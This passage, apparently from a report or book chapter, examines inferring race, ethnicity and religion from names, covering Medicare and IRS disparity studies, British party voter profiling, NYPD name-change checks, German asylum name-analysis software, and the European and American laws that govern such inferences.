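Medicare does not discard these records. Its method, Medicare Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (MBISG), combines them with BISG probabilities, first names, and details such as the person's insurance coverage. The Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Medicare Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (MBISG) File User Guide* (2026), written for researchers who use Medicare data, gives these concordance statistics:

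| Group | Concordance |
|---|---|
| Asian American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.99 |
| Black | 0.99 |
| Hispanic | 0.97 |
| White | 0.97 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.84 |

Standard BISG reaches about 0.93 to 0.95 for the four larger groups. Much of the improvement probably comes from the existing race records, so another agency could not expect the same accuracy from names and addresses alone.

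The guide advises caution with the American Indian estimates and advises against drawing any conclusions from the multiracial ones. *Consistency in Self-Reported Race-and-Ethnicity Over Time* investigates one possible reason these groups are hard to classify, which is that people change their answers. If someone reports two races in one survey and one in the next, no classifier can match both answers.

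For 90% of people in the Medicare file, one group has a probability above 0.90. Weighting by these probabilities should therefore hide much less of a gap between groups than it did in the North Carolina test of party registration, where many voters had intermediate probabilities. But if many American Indians are given a low probability of being American Indian, most of the weight in their group's average could still come from other people, which would make their care look closer to everyone else's than it is.

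The Chronic Conditions Warehouse also describes multiple imputation, in which a researcher makes several copies of the data and, in each copy, randomly assigns each person to a group according to the probabilities. The researcher then analyses each copy and combines the results. This accounts for uncertainty about each person's race, but it can hide the same gaps as weighting, because the random assignment does not depend on the care each person received. The guide calls MBISG unsuitable for statements about individuals, so a hospital should not use it to fill in a patient's record.

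### Tax audits of Black Americans

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses whom to audit without knowing taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked whether it nevertheless audits Black taxpayers more often. They applied BIFSG to about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000, and calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways.

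The first was weighting, which gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else. The second was a regression that measured how steeply the audit rate rose with the probability of being Black. It gave a gap of 1.34 percentage points instead of 0.81. In a large sample with calibrated probabilities, the two results are related to the true gap as follows:

weighted gap = true gap − *A* / (variance of being Black)
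regression gap = true gap + *C* / (variance of the probability)

*A* is the average covariance between being Black and being audited, among people with the same probability of being Black. *C* is the average covariance between that probability and being audited, among people of the same race. If both are positive, weighting underestimates the gap and regression overestimates it, so the true gap is between the two estimates.

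To check the signs, government economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race. Black taxpayers were audited more often than other taxpayers with the same probability of being Black, so *A* was positive. Within each race, people with higher probabilities were also audited more often, so *C* was positive too. Elzayn and colleagues therefore conclude that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Data from six other states gave similar results for both covariances.

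This handles classification error better than choosing one method and hoping its assumption holds. The CFPB's estimates in the Ally case came from a similar regression, so they could have been too high for the same reason.

Most of the audit gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers with low or moderate incomes. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to face an audit. The IRS audited Black claimants more often at every level of underreported tax, so differences in underreporting did not explain this disparity.

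Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the IRS's main programme for choosing EITC audits, which looked for people who had claimed too much in credits, often because a child did not meet the rules. It gave less priority to claimants who hid business income, and those who hid the most were disproportionately not Black. The researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate a system that looked for the largest total underpayment. Under that system, the IRS would have audited Black claimants less often than others and found more unpaid tax, though each audit would have cost more.

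### The agency's response

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits, though any estimate was very uncertain. He promised that the IRS would not use estimates of race to select individuals for audit. By September, the IRS (2023) reported that its internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. The agency planned far fewer EITC audits and had changed how its software used information about where children live.

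New EITC audits then fell by 53%, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). A cut of this size could roughly halve the percentage-point gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants. But if the IRS still chose claimants in the same way, the ratio of their audit rates would stay about the same.

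The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model and was developing two alternatives. It planned to use BIFSG to measure the results, but TIGTA found that the IRS had set no targets for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to define measures of success. A comparison with the 2014 figures would require repeating both of the study's methods, because changing how the IRS selects people could also change each method's error in estimating the gap.

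### How journalists treat scientists' names

In some studies of science, the name itself may cause the unequal treatment, whereas in the tax study it was only a clue to race. Peng, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2024), in *Author Mentions in Science News Reveal Widespread Disparities across Name-Inferred Ethnicity*, asked whether journalists covering a research paper are less likely to name its author if that name is not Anglo. They used Ethnea to classify the author names on 100,486 papers covered in 223,587 stories by American news outlets.

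Journalists were less likely to name authors with non-Anglo names, especially East Asian and African ones, even after the researchers controlled for the author's prestige, the topic and the news outlet. Journalists had chosen to cover every paper in the data, so differences in newsworthiness are a less likely explanation. The location of the author's institution accounted for part of the gap, perhaps because interviews abroad are harder to arrange. But even among authors working in the United States, journalists more often replaced non-Anglo names with the author's institution.

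In this study, a classification error is a label that doesn't match how journalists read a name. If Ethnea labels a Black American chemist named Johnson "English", it is wrong about her identity but may be right about how a journalist reads her name. For the same reason, the study cannot show how journalists treat Black American scientists, many of whom have names that readers would not associate with any minority. The same label would be an error in a count of Black scientists, which Kozlowski and colleagues tried to produce, because that count depends on identity.

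BIRDiE would be a poor choice for the journalism study because it assumes that names do not have the effect the researchers were looking for.

Ethnea is still an imperfect measure of perception because it relies on where people with a name work, while a journalist might take someone named Lee to be English, Chinese or Korean. If such mismatches are unrelated to how journalists treat the authors, they mix the groups and make the measured gap too small. Researchers can instead ask people what origin they associate with each name, as the email experiment with lawyers did for race. Journalists may also have seen an author's photograph or spoken to them, in which case the name was not their only clue.

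## Singling people out by name: campaigns, marketing, policing and migration

A classifier's errors about individuals matter much more when someone uses it to choose whom to contact, investigate or disbelieve than when they use it to compare groups.

Suppose a group makes up 1% of a population of 10,000, and a classifier flags 90% of the group's members and 2% of everyone else. It flags 90 of the 100 members and 198 of the 9,900 other people, so only 31% of the 288 people flagged belong to the group.

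The same output is good enough to measure the group. Anyone who knows the classifier's two rates can work out the number of members:

(288 − 0.02 × 10,000) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 100

This gives exactly the right total, but it does not show which 90 of the 288 people are members. With the same two rates, precision depends on the size of the group:

| Group's share of 10,000 people | Members flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
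|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 140 | 95% |

For a precision of 90% with the 1% group, the classifier could wrongly flag only 10 of the 9,900 people outside it, or about 0.1%. A user can raise precision by flagging only the most distinctive names, but will then miss more members of the group. Whether a precision of 31% is good enough depends on what happens to the 69% of flagged people who are not members.

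### Mailing lists and candidate searches

Marketers can tolerate low precision. If a leaflet costs 50p to send, posting one to all 10,000 people costs £5,000, or £50 for each of the 100 members it reaches. Posting it only to the 288 people flagged costs £144, or £1.60 for each of the 90 members reached. The 198 people flagged wrongly get a leaflet they probably throw away.

Companies have sold ethnic mailing lists based on people's names for decades. The American firm Ethnic Technologies, for example, sells software that assigns an ethnicity, a religion and a preferred language to each person on a customer list, mainly from their name and neighbourhood. Errors become more serious if a company uses such a list to exclude people from an offer. People who are never shown a cheaper loan or a vacant flat have no reason to suspect that their names were the cause.

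Recruiting tools such as SeekOut have offered diversity filters, which use names among other clues to narrow a search to candidates who are probably Black or Hispanic, for instance. Employers use these filters to find people their usual searches miss, but a filter that relied mainly on names would miss many of the same people. Name-based software misclassified most of the Black scholars in Lockhart and colleagues' survey, and such a filter might leave out a Black engineer named Michael Johnson.

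American law also limits what an employer may do with the results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 generally forbids employers to select people by race, including race guessed from a name. In March 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the act, warned that diversity programmes can break the law if they use race to decide who enters a pool of candidates. Using a filter to advertise a job more widely is therefore legally safer than interviewing only the people the filter returns.

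### Ten million British voters

British political parties can easily classify most of the electorate by name, because they are legally entitled to the full electoral register, which lists the names and addresses of about 40 million voters. *Democracy disrupted?* (2018), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found that all three main parties had used software to predict voters' ethnicity and age from their names. They used the predictions to decide who should receive certain political messages.

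The regulator considered a predicted ethnicity to be personal information once a party attaches it to a named voter. It is then an opinion about that person's ethnicity, which is very likely to be special category data. A wrong guess could also break the rule that personal data must be accurate. Some of the parties had assumed that a predicted ethnicity was not personal information because it was a guess rather than a fact, so they saw no need to tell voters about it.

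The parties doubted that the software was useful, and one said it might stop using it. Their doubts were reasonable for at least some groups. For example, a party that used a tool like Ethnicity Estimator to reach Black Caribbean voters would miss most of them.

The ICO wrote to 11 parties, gave them three months to report what they had changed, and said that audits would follow. It audited seven parties between June and September 2019, according to Research Live's *ICO rules political parties must improve data practices*, and published its findings in November 2020. The Conservative Party had bought what the regulator called onomastic data, information derived from people's names. Computer Weekly's *Conservatives broke data law to racially profile millions* reports that the party had used the data to add estimates of country of origin, ethnic origin and religion to the records of 10 million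 voters, more than a fifth of the electorate.

A campaign can use such labels even if they are crude. In the BBC's *Your data and how it is used to gain your vote*, Jim Killock of the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group gives the example of a party that might infer from the name Mohammed that a voter comes from an immigrant family, and send him a different message about immigration from the one his neighbours receive. The party wastes a message if it guesses wrong, but better accuracy would not remove the objection, because the party would still be sorting him by origin and religion without his knowledge.

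Voters had little chance of finding out how parties used their data. The Open Rights Group asked people to request the data that parties held about them, but few received a reply. Those replies showed that the Liberal Democrats had estimated people's ages from their names. The BBC asked the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats how they used the data, and none answered.

The 2020 audit report did not plainly say that the Conservatives had broken the law. John Whittingdale, the minister responsible for data, told the House of Commons that the party had not acted illegally. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, reluctantly contradicted him when she gave evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 26 January 2021 (*Oral evidence*, 2021). She first said that her office had recommended deleting the data because the party had no legal basis for collecting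 them. When John Nicolson, a Scottish National Party MP, pressed her on whether that made the collection illegal, she replied, "It was illegal to collect the ethnicity data."

By then the party had deleted the data. Denham described her approach as "engagement first, enforcement second". She said the party had acted on her office's recommendation, and that she would have ordered the deletion if it had refused.

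This approach got the data deleted, but it left the legal position less settled than an order might have. The party could have appealed against an order, and a tribunal would then have had to decide whether the collection was lawful. Denham's answer is the regulator's considered view, but not a court ruling. Her answer was also clearest about ethnicity. She said that data on religion need the same higher standard of justification, but when Nicolson asked whether the smaller parties had collected any, she said she would have to check the audits.

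Open Rights Group complained in *ICO’s Elizabeth Denham Confirms illegal racial voter profiling by the Conservative Party* that the regulator still had not explained what parties may do. Denham had told the committee that guidance for political campaigns would appear within weeks. Deleting the data also could not undo any targeting the party had already done with it.

### Immigration quotas from the names of 1790

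The US government once used surnames to decide how many immigrants to admit from each country. The Immigration Act of 1924 set a total of about 150,000 a year for countries outside the Americas and required officials to divide it in proportion to the national origins of the American population in 1920. The act left out the descendants of slaves, Native Americans and most people of Asian descent, so in practice the calculation covered only White Americans.

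Officials had immigration records and census questions about birthplace for families who had arrived recently, but little except names for the descendants of the colonial population, who made up more than two fifths of White Americans. They started from the Census Bureau's 1909 report on the population of 1790, in which staff had sorted the surnames of heads of families by apparent nationality. The report classified more than 80% of the White population as English.

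That figure was much too high. Many German and Irish families had adopted English spellings, so a Schmidt who had become Smith counted as English. Many surnames were also common in more than one part of the British Isles. Irish and German American groups objected, and the officials asked the American Council of Learned Societies, a federation of scholarly associations, for a better estimate.

Howard Barker, a genealogist, worked on the surnames for the council. He counted only surnames that were distinctive of one country, then scaled up the counts according to how common those surnames were in that country, much as Chasalow and colleagues later did with their Chinese and Japanese lists. The council's study lowered the estimated English share of the 1790 population to about 60%.

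These revisions changed the quotas by thousands of places a year.

| Annual quota | Temporary quotas, based on the 1890 census | First calculation by national origin, 1927 | Final quotas, 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain and Northern Ireland | 34,007 | 73,039 | 65,721 |
| Germany | 51,227 | 23,428 | 25,957 |
| Irish Free State | 28,567 | 13,862 | 17,853 |

A rough calculation shows why the names mattered so much. If colonial descendants made up 43% of the population that counted, their origins determined about 64,500 of the 150,000 places. Reclassifying one percentage point of the 1790 population from English to Irish therefore moved about 645 places a year from Britain to Ireland.

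Officials assigned each immigrant to a quota by country of birth, so the surname analysis did not single out anyone directly. But errors in the estimated totals still affected individuals. Classifying an Irish settler in eighteenth-century Pennsylvania as English, for example, could lower Ireland's quota and leave an Irish applicant without a visa. The quotas took effect in July 1929 after two postponements. Congress kept the national-origins system, with changes, until the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965 abolished it.

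### Muslim pupils in Béziers

Robert Ménard, the mayor of Béziers in southern France, used first names to make a much cruder count. In May 2015 he said on television that 64.6% of the pupils in the town's state primary and nursery schools were Muslim. He said the town hall had the children's names, class by class, and that first names reveal a person's religion. He added that he knew he was not allowed to do this.

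A count like this can be roughly right even if the person counting misclassifies many children. Suppose 60% of pupils come from Muslim families, and the person counting recognises 95% of them but also counts 10% of the others, perhaps because names such as Sarah and Adam are popular with families of several religions. The count would be 0.95 × 60% + 0.10 × 40% = 61%. Where only 5% of pupils come from Muslim families, the same error rates would give 14%, nearly three times the true figure.

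A larger problem is that names reflect the parents' taste and, often, where the family came from, but do not show whether a six-year-old, or even the parents, practise Islam. A figure with a decimal place suggests that the town hall had measured religion directly, when it had only counted names.

French law makes it a crime, with few exceptions, to store data that reveal people's ethnic origin or religion without their consent. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Prosecutors opened an investigation the day after the broadcast, and police searched the town hall. The town hall then denied that it kept any file on pupils' religion, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case. The offence requires a record, and someone can count the names on a class list without creating one. Such a law is therefore easier to enforce against a party that labels 10 million records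 than against an official who counts names by hand.

### Name changes in New York

The New York Police Department (NYPD) treated a change of name as a possible warning sign of terrorism. The Associated Press reported in October 2011 that the department's intelligence division had been obtaining court records of people who changed their names. Officers ran background checks on those whose names suggested they might be Muslim. They were interested both in people who had taken Arabic names, who might be converts, and in people who had replaced Arabic names with Western ones. The checks could include criminal histories, travel records, business licences and immigration documents, and police kept the results on file.

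The police had in mind cases such as David Headley, who helped to plan the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. He was born Daood Gilani and had changed his name to make travelling easier. But officers had to infer a person's religion from their name, and then a possible threat from their religion. Even if every guess about religion had been right, the second inference would almost always have been wrong, because hardly any Muslims who change their names are terrorists.

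Even if as many as one in 10,000 people who change their names were planning an attack, and the checks flagged that person and 2% of the others, officers would have about 200 innocent people to investigate for each guilty one. People change their names because they marry, convert, or want to avoid discrimination in the job market. The practice therefore exposed some people to police attention for trying to escape the effects of having a Muslim name.

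The name checks were part of a wider programme of Muslim surveillance, which also covered mosques, shops and student groups. In 2012 Thomas Galati, who commanded the intelligence division, testified that reports from another part of the programme, the Demographics Unit, had not produced a lead in his time there. His testimony did not cover the name checks, so it is only indirect evidence about their value.

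Muslims in New Jersey sued over the programme in 2012, and their complaint included the files on people who changed their names. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2014, but an appeals court revived it the next year in *Hassan v. City of New York*. The court held that the plaintiffs could sue for religious discrimination even if the police had meant to prevent terrorism rather than to harm Muslims. The parties settled in 2018, before any court ruled on the name checks themselves. The NYPD agreed not to carry out surveillance based on religion or ethnicity without other grounds for suspicion, and the city admitted no wrongdoing.

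### Asylum seekers in Germany

Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used software to check where asylum applicants come from based on their names. It introduced the software along with tools that analyse dialects and phone data. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) reports that the agency's reputation had suffered after asylum applications rose sharply in 2015. In 2017, applicants challenged 73.4% of its rejections in court and won 22% of the cases. Stephan Scheel, a sociologist who has studied the agency, told Mrkaja that technology was supposed to restore its reputation.

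The procedure applies to applicants with Arabic names who have no passport or similar document showing the name in Latin letters. An applicant types their name in Arabic script and states their country of origin. The program converts the name into a standard Latin spelling so that different offices spell it the same way. It also produces a report on the name's likely origin, which the official can use at the asylum interview.

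The German federal government described the software in *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018), an answer to members of parliament. The software's model contains about a billion names from around the world, split into their parts, with statistics on how often each part occurs. The agency expected to spend about €3.1 million on the software from 2017 to 2019.

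The agency tested it on 20,000 real names from each Arab country, taken from a separate commercial database. The success rate was 85–90% for countries such as Syria and Iraq, but only about 35% for the Maghreb, the region of North Africa that includes Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. The government suggested that the historical influence of French and Italian might explain the difference.

The same answer lists the stated origins of 6,284 Arabic-speaking applicants without passports whose dialects the agency had analysed by November 2018. About 34% said they came from Syria or Iraq, and 30% from Algeria, Morocco or Tunisia. If the applicants whose names the agency analysed had similar origins, the software worked poorly for almost as many people as it worked well for.

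Suppose 100 applicants say they are Moroccan, and 95 are telling the truth. If the software contradicted applicants every time it failed, it would contradict 65% of the truthful ones, or about 62 people. Even if it also contradicted all five of the others, only 5 of the 67 contradicted applicants, or 7%, would have given a false origin. For Syrians, with a success rate of 90%, that share would be about one in three. In practice, some failures produce no clear result, so the software would contradict fewer truthful applicants.

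A second government answer, the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, reports that the agency used the name analysis 27,385 times in 2022 and 16,654 times in the first half of 2023. The table compares the results with those of the other two tools.

| Share of reports, % | Supported the applicant | Did not support the applicant | No usable result |
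|---|---|---|---|
| Names, early reports (to April 2018) | 25 | 34 | 41 |
| Names, 2022 | 26 | 25 | 49 |
| Dialect, 2022 | 78 | 22 | – |
| Phone data, January to October 2018 | 32 | 2 | 65 |

About half of the name analysis's usable results in 2022 contradicted the applicant's stated origins, compared with about 6% of usable results from phone data. It is unlikely that half of these applicants were lying about their origins, so many of the contradictions were probably errors. The comparison is rough, because the tools cover different applicants and years, and officials enter the results by hand. Dialect analysis also has an easier task, since it distinguishes broad regions rather than countries.

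The agency cannot say how many contradictions were errors, because officials record only whether a report supports what the applicant said. They do not recheck the report after establishing the person's origin by other means. When members of parliament asked how often the software had been wrong, the German federal government replied that it had no "error rate" in that sense.

According to the later answer, the software also shows whether a name is common or rare in the country the applicant has given. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if a name is common in both Syria and Lebanon, the report will support a Lebanese applicant who claims to be Syrian. A name can also be rare in Syria because its bearer belongs to a minority there, and members of a persecuted minority may have especially good reasons to seek asylum. To judge a claim, an official would need to know how much more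 common the name is in the stated country than in the other countries the applicant might come from.

The government's main defence is that the report is only one clue, since applicants can explain any contradiction at the interview and the official decides on all the evidence. This protects an applicant only if the official knows how weak the clue is. An official who has heard that the software is right 85–90% of the time may press a truthful Moroccan much harder than a 35% success rate would justify. Applicants are also poorly placed to challenge the report. The agency tells them about their general duty to help establish their identity, but the government, citing the developer's intellectual property, would not explain in detail how the software makes its predictions.

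The government cites as its legal basis a section of the Asylum Act that requires officials to secure an applicant's identity. It argues that officials need a consistent spelling of Arabic names when there is no passport to copy from. That is a good reason to convert the names, but it does not explain why the agency also needs to predict a country.

The courts have not settled the question. In 2018 the German government knew of no court case about an asylum rejection based largely on name analysis. Such cases may be rare because officials who doubt an applicant's origin can usually give other reasons. In February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had acted unlawfully when it searched asylum seekers' phones without first considering less intrusive methods. That ruling concerned phone data, and the agency kept using name analysis.

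## Deciding whether to classify people by name

Tax audits of Black Americans are a good argument for classifying people by name. Researchers could show that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at higher rates only by estimating race from names and addresses, and the IRS then cut the audits responsible for much of the disparity. An organisation can treat groups unequally without recording who belongs to them, and neither its managers nor its critics can prove the unequal treatment without either a record or an estimate of who belongs to each group.

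Laws meant to protect people are often the reason records are missing. Cheng and colleagues note that many American agencies lack data on race partly because of the Privacy Act of 1974. They also warn that an agency may underestimate a disparity if it studies only the people whose race it knows.

Opponents can reply that a bad estimate may be worse than none. In the example of the 100 applicants named Johnson, weighting by probability hid a real gap in denial rates. A lender could present that result as proof of fairness. The need to measure discrimination therefore justifies classifying people by name only if the method can detect the kind of discrimination in question.

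### Labels nobody agreed to

One objection is that the people classified did not consent. Lockhart and colleagues argue that assigning people a category denies their authority over their own identity, especially if they chose a name that does not signal a category. They also see automated classification as continuing a history in which colonial administrators and eugenicists imposed categories on populations.

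An auditor can answer that a label has almost no effect on the person if it is used only to calculate a total and then deleted. This is a good answer to someone worried about consequences, but not to someone who thinks assigning the label is itself wrong. It also doesn't apply to a political party or marketer that stores the label beside the person's name.

A second objection is that the errors fall mostly on certain groups. An audit that misses most Black people in wealthy neighbourhoods could overlook discrimination against them. Abandoning the audit would not help them either. A survey can measure the errors and often correct them, but many users never pay for one.

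The third objection is that the same tools help people who want to discriminate. Cheng and colleagues write that making race easier to infer makes discrimination easier both to detect and to practise. Refusing to run an audit would not stop anyone else from using these tools, since the software and many lists of names are public. However, an audit that saves a label for each person creates a new list, which a hacker, another department or a later government could misuse. Auditors can avoid most of this risk by keeping only the totals.

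### Inferred ethnicity in European law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from collecting, storing or using personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" or religious beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The article does not specify whether this covers data that only supports a guess about a person's ethnicity.

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU largely settled whether Article 9 of the GDPR covers data from which a sensitive fact can only be deduced. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The court ruled that Article 9 covers such data because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

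The court's reasoning applies at least as strongly to ethnicity. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin and data "concerning" sexual orientation. The court accepted that "revealing" naturally includes indirect clues, then gave "concerning" the same broad meaning.

Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* calls this a very broad interpretation. Taken literally, it could make almost every customer list sensitive, because most names allow some guess about origin. The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has a more practical test. According to the ICO's *What is special category data?*, a company can hold names without special justification, but needs it if it intends to infer ethnicity from them or to treat people differently because of such an inference.

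The restrictions apply however confident the company is in the inference, so a classifier that misses most Black Caribbean people is subject to the same restrictions as an accurate one. Its inaccuracy is also a problem for its user, because the ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* requires systems that infer personal data to be "sufficiently statistically accurate".

The ICO's *Special category data* lists ten conditions under which an organisation may use special category data. One of them, substantial public interest, covers 23 specific purposes in UK law. "Equality of opportunity or treatment" is the most useful for an audit. It lets an organisation use the data to check whether it treats ethnic groups equally, but not to make decisions about particular people. Another covers political parties, but only for data on political opinions, so it could not have justified the Conservative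 Party's ethnicity labels. Public authorities should also consider whether they could get the same results with less risk to privacy, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Public sector equality duty and data protection*.

A 2025 draft of an EU reform would have removed this protection from name-based labels by limiting sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that the statement "I am Muslim" would still have been protected, but a religion inferred from other data would not. *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) reports that the European Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal that November, to the relief of the chair of the EU's data protection board.

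The rest of the reform is not yet law. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Parliament still had to agree on its own position.

### Bias testing and the biometric ban

The EU's AI Act gives organisations a separate legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias in AI systems. This basis originally covered only developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. A new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the extension on the ground that detecting bias is a substantial public interest, one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the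 GDPR.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the conditions for using sensitive data to correct bias. An organisation may use such data only if it cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must replace names with codes or protect identities in a similar way, restrict access, and record why it needed the sensitive data. It must delete the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

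It also must not let "other parties" have access to the data. It is unclear whether a contractor counts as another party, so running the classifier on a company's own computers is legally safer than sending its customers' names to a vendor's server.

Article 4a does not help a bank whose staff make every lending decision without AI. It also permits but does not require bias testing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and lending, which include checking for bias, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

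The Act also bans AI systems that use people's biometric data to sort them individually by race, religion or certain other traits. This ban does not cover typed names, because biometric data come from technical analysis of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a fingerprint. The way someone writes a signature can also be such a characteristic. A tool that guessed race from a name and a photograph could break the ban because it used the photograph. The 2026 amendments added new prohibitions on sexual images but left this ban unchanged.

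### The American approach

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 9. Federal law mostly regulates how organisations use a label. A company can usually sell a list of people and their probable ethnicities, but an employer who uses it to decide whom to interview may break the law. Some states also restrict the data themselves. Virginia, for example, requires many businesses to get consumers' consent before using data that reveal racial or ethnic origin.

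Cheng and colleagues describe the principle behind much of this law as "anti-classification", the idea that governments and businesses should not make decisions based on race. A rival principle, "anti-subordination", holds that the law should help historically oppressed groups, and may accept racial classification to do so. An audit fits either principle if nobody uses its results to treat people differently because of race. An American lender can therefore run an audit more easily than a European lender, but a racial gap alone proves less since the 2026 credit rule.

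### Five principles and three requests

Lockhart and colleagues propose five principles for inferring demographic traits from names. They do not expect every project to satisfy all five, because which ones apply depends on the data and the question.

1. Be willing to refuse. Researchers rarely infer disability or class from names, however useful the information would be, and the same restraint may be right for ethnicity.
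2. Match the method to the mechanism. Names are suited to studying how other people perceive someone, and unsuited to studying identity or legal status.
3. Build the classifier for the population. In Indramayu, a regency in Indonesia, parents' choice of Javanese, Indonesian or Arabic names indicates how religious they are. A model based on this worked well there but would not work in many other places.
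4. Use only groups that the classifier identifies accurately.
5. Estimate only totals, and survey some of the target population to measure the error.

Three invented requests illustrate the principles. In the first, a British bank wants to know whether it rejects Pakistani and Black Caribbean loan applicants more often than White British ones. The question concerns the applicants' own ethnicity, so the second principle counts against using names. Under the fifth principle, however, the bank could run the names of its approved and rejected applicants through a classifier that returns only totals, as Ethnicity Estimator does, and survey a sample of applicants to correct the totals.

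Under the fourth principle, the bank should do this only for the Pakistani applicants. Ethnicity Estimator identifies most Pakistanis but few Black Caribbeans, so the bank would have to ask Black Caribbean applicants directly. The fifth principle also rules out using inferred race as a variable in a regression, which Colorado's draft rule would require of life insurers.

In the second request, a recruiter wants software that picks out Black engineers from a database of CVs. This is a case for refusal, because the filter would have to label individuals and would miss many of the engineers it was meant to find. The British equality condition would not cover using the filter to choose candidates. The recruiter could instead advertise more widely and invite applicants to state their ethnicity on a separate form, to see whether the advertising worked.

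The third request comes from a researcher who suspects that journal reviewers are harsher on authors with East Asian names. Inferring ethnicity from names suits this question if the reviewers see the names. Lockhart and colleagues approve of an earlier study of this kind, which compared East Asian names with names of British origin and did not try to separate Black from White Americans. Adding a comparison of men and women would be a mistake, because the most popular tool for inferring gender mislabels 43% of Chinese women. A better design would send reviewers the same manuscript under randomly chosen names, which would avoid classifying real authors.

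### What the alternatives cost

The main alternatives to relying on names alone are to ask everyone, to survey a sample, or to link the names to records in which people have stated their ethnicity.

| Method | Main cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Names alone | Software | Mislabelling that differs by group |
| Asking everyone | Contacting everyone, with reminders | People who do not reply |
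| Names, corrected by a survey | Several hundred answers or more | Chance, and people who do not reply |
| Encrypted linkage | Legal agreements and specialist software | People who cannot be matched |

Asking people directly gives them control over the answer and shows where the categories do not fit. In Lockhart and colleagues' survey, 5.9% of participants described their race or ethnicity in their own words instead of choosing a listed category. A classifier would have given most of them a standard label. Asking may also be legal where it seems illegal. Regulation B, for example, has long let American lenders ask applicants their race to test the lenders' own compliance.

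The weakness is non-response, as only 14% of the scholars took part even after two reminders. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a population, and 10% of its members reply compared with 15% of everyone else. The group would then make up only 7% of the replies, however many people the researchers contacted.

Surveying a sample is much cheaper than asking everyone. Suppose the bank has 50,000 applicants and its classifier labels 5,000 of them Pakistani. The bank gets answers from 400 randomly chosen people with that label and 400 without it. At £10 an answer, this costs £8,000, compared with £500,000 for all applicants. If 360 of the 400 people with the label are Pakistani, then about 4,500 of the 5,000 are, give or take 150. If 4 of the 400 without the label are Pakistani, the classifier has missed about 450 people, but the true number could be from about 120 to 1,150. Because this second estimate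 is less certain, the bank should mostly survey people without the label. To correct a gap in rejection rates, it would also need to compare the outcomes of the people it surveyed.

An organisation with many self-reports can train its own model on them, as Cheng and colleagues did with patient records. Their model was more accurate than BIFSG, especially for minorities, and could estimate Asians and Pacific Islanders separately. Most of the gain came from the model's greater flexibility.

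Linking a bank's records to those of a public body that records ethnicity avoids guessing ethnicity from names. The two could encrypt the names and birth dates in their records, match them by secure computation, and learn only how many applicants in each group the bank had rejected. This requires a willing partner and a legal basis for sharing, and the AI Act's bar on access by other parties might rule it out for bias tests under Article 4a. People who have changed their surname or whose names have several spellings are harder to match, which causes some errors. Very small totals could also reveal an individual's ethnicity, so the partners would have to suppress them.

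### Questions for a vendor

A buyer who still wants a name-based classifier should ask the vendor these questions:

1. What does the label mean, and where did the training labels come from? "Nigerian" could mean citizenship, a work address in Nigeria, or a guess by another classifier.
2. What are the recall and precision for each group, among people who stated their own ethnicity and resemble our customers? Overall accuracy is not an adequate answer.
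3. What does the software return for a name it cannot classify? Lockhart and colleagues recommend distinguishing names with too little data from well-documented names, such as Lee, that several groups share. More data could help only with the first kind.
4. Are the probabilities calibrated for a population like ours, and can we adjust them if they are not?
5. Can the software return only totals? A buyer who needs only totals should not receive a label for each person.
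6. Can we run it on our own computers? If not, who can see the names, how long does the vendor keep them, and does it use them to train other products?
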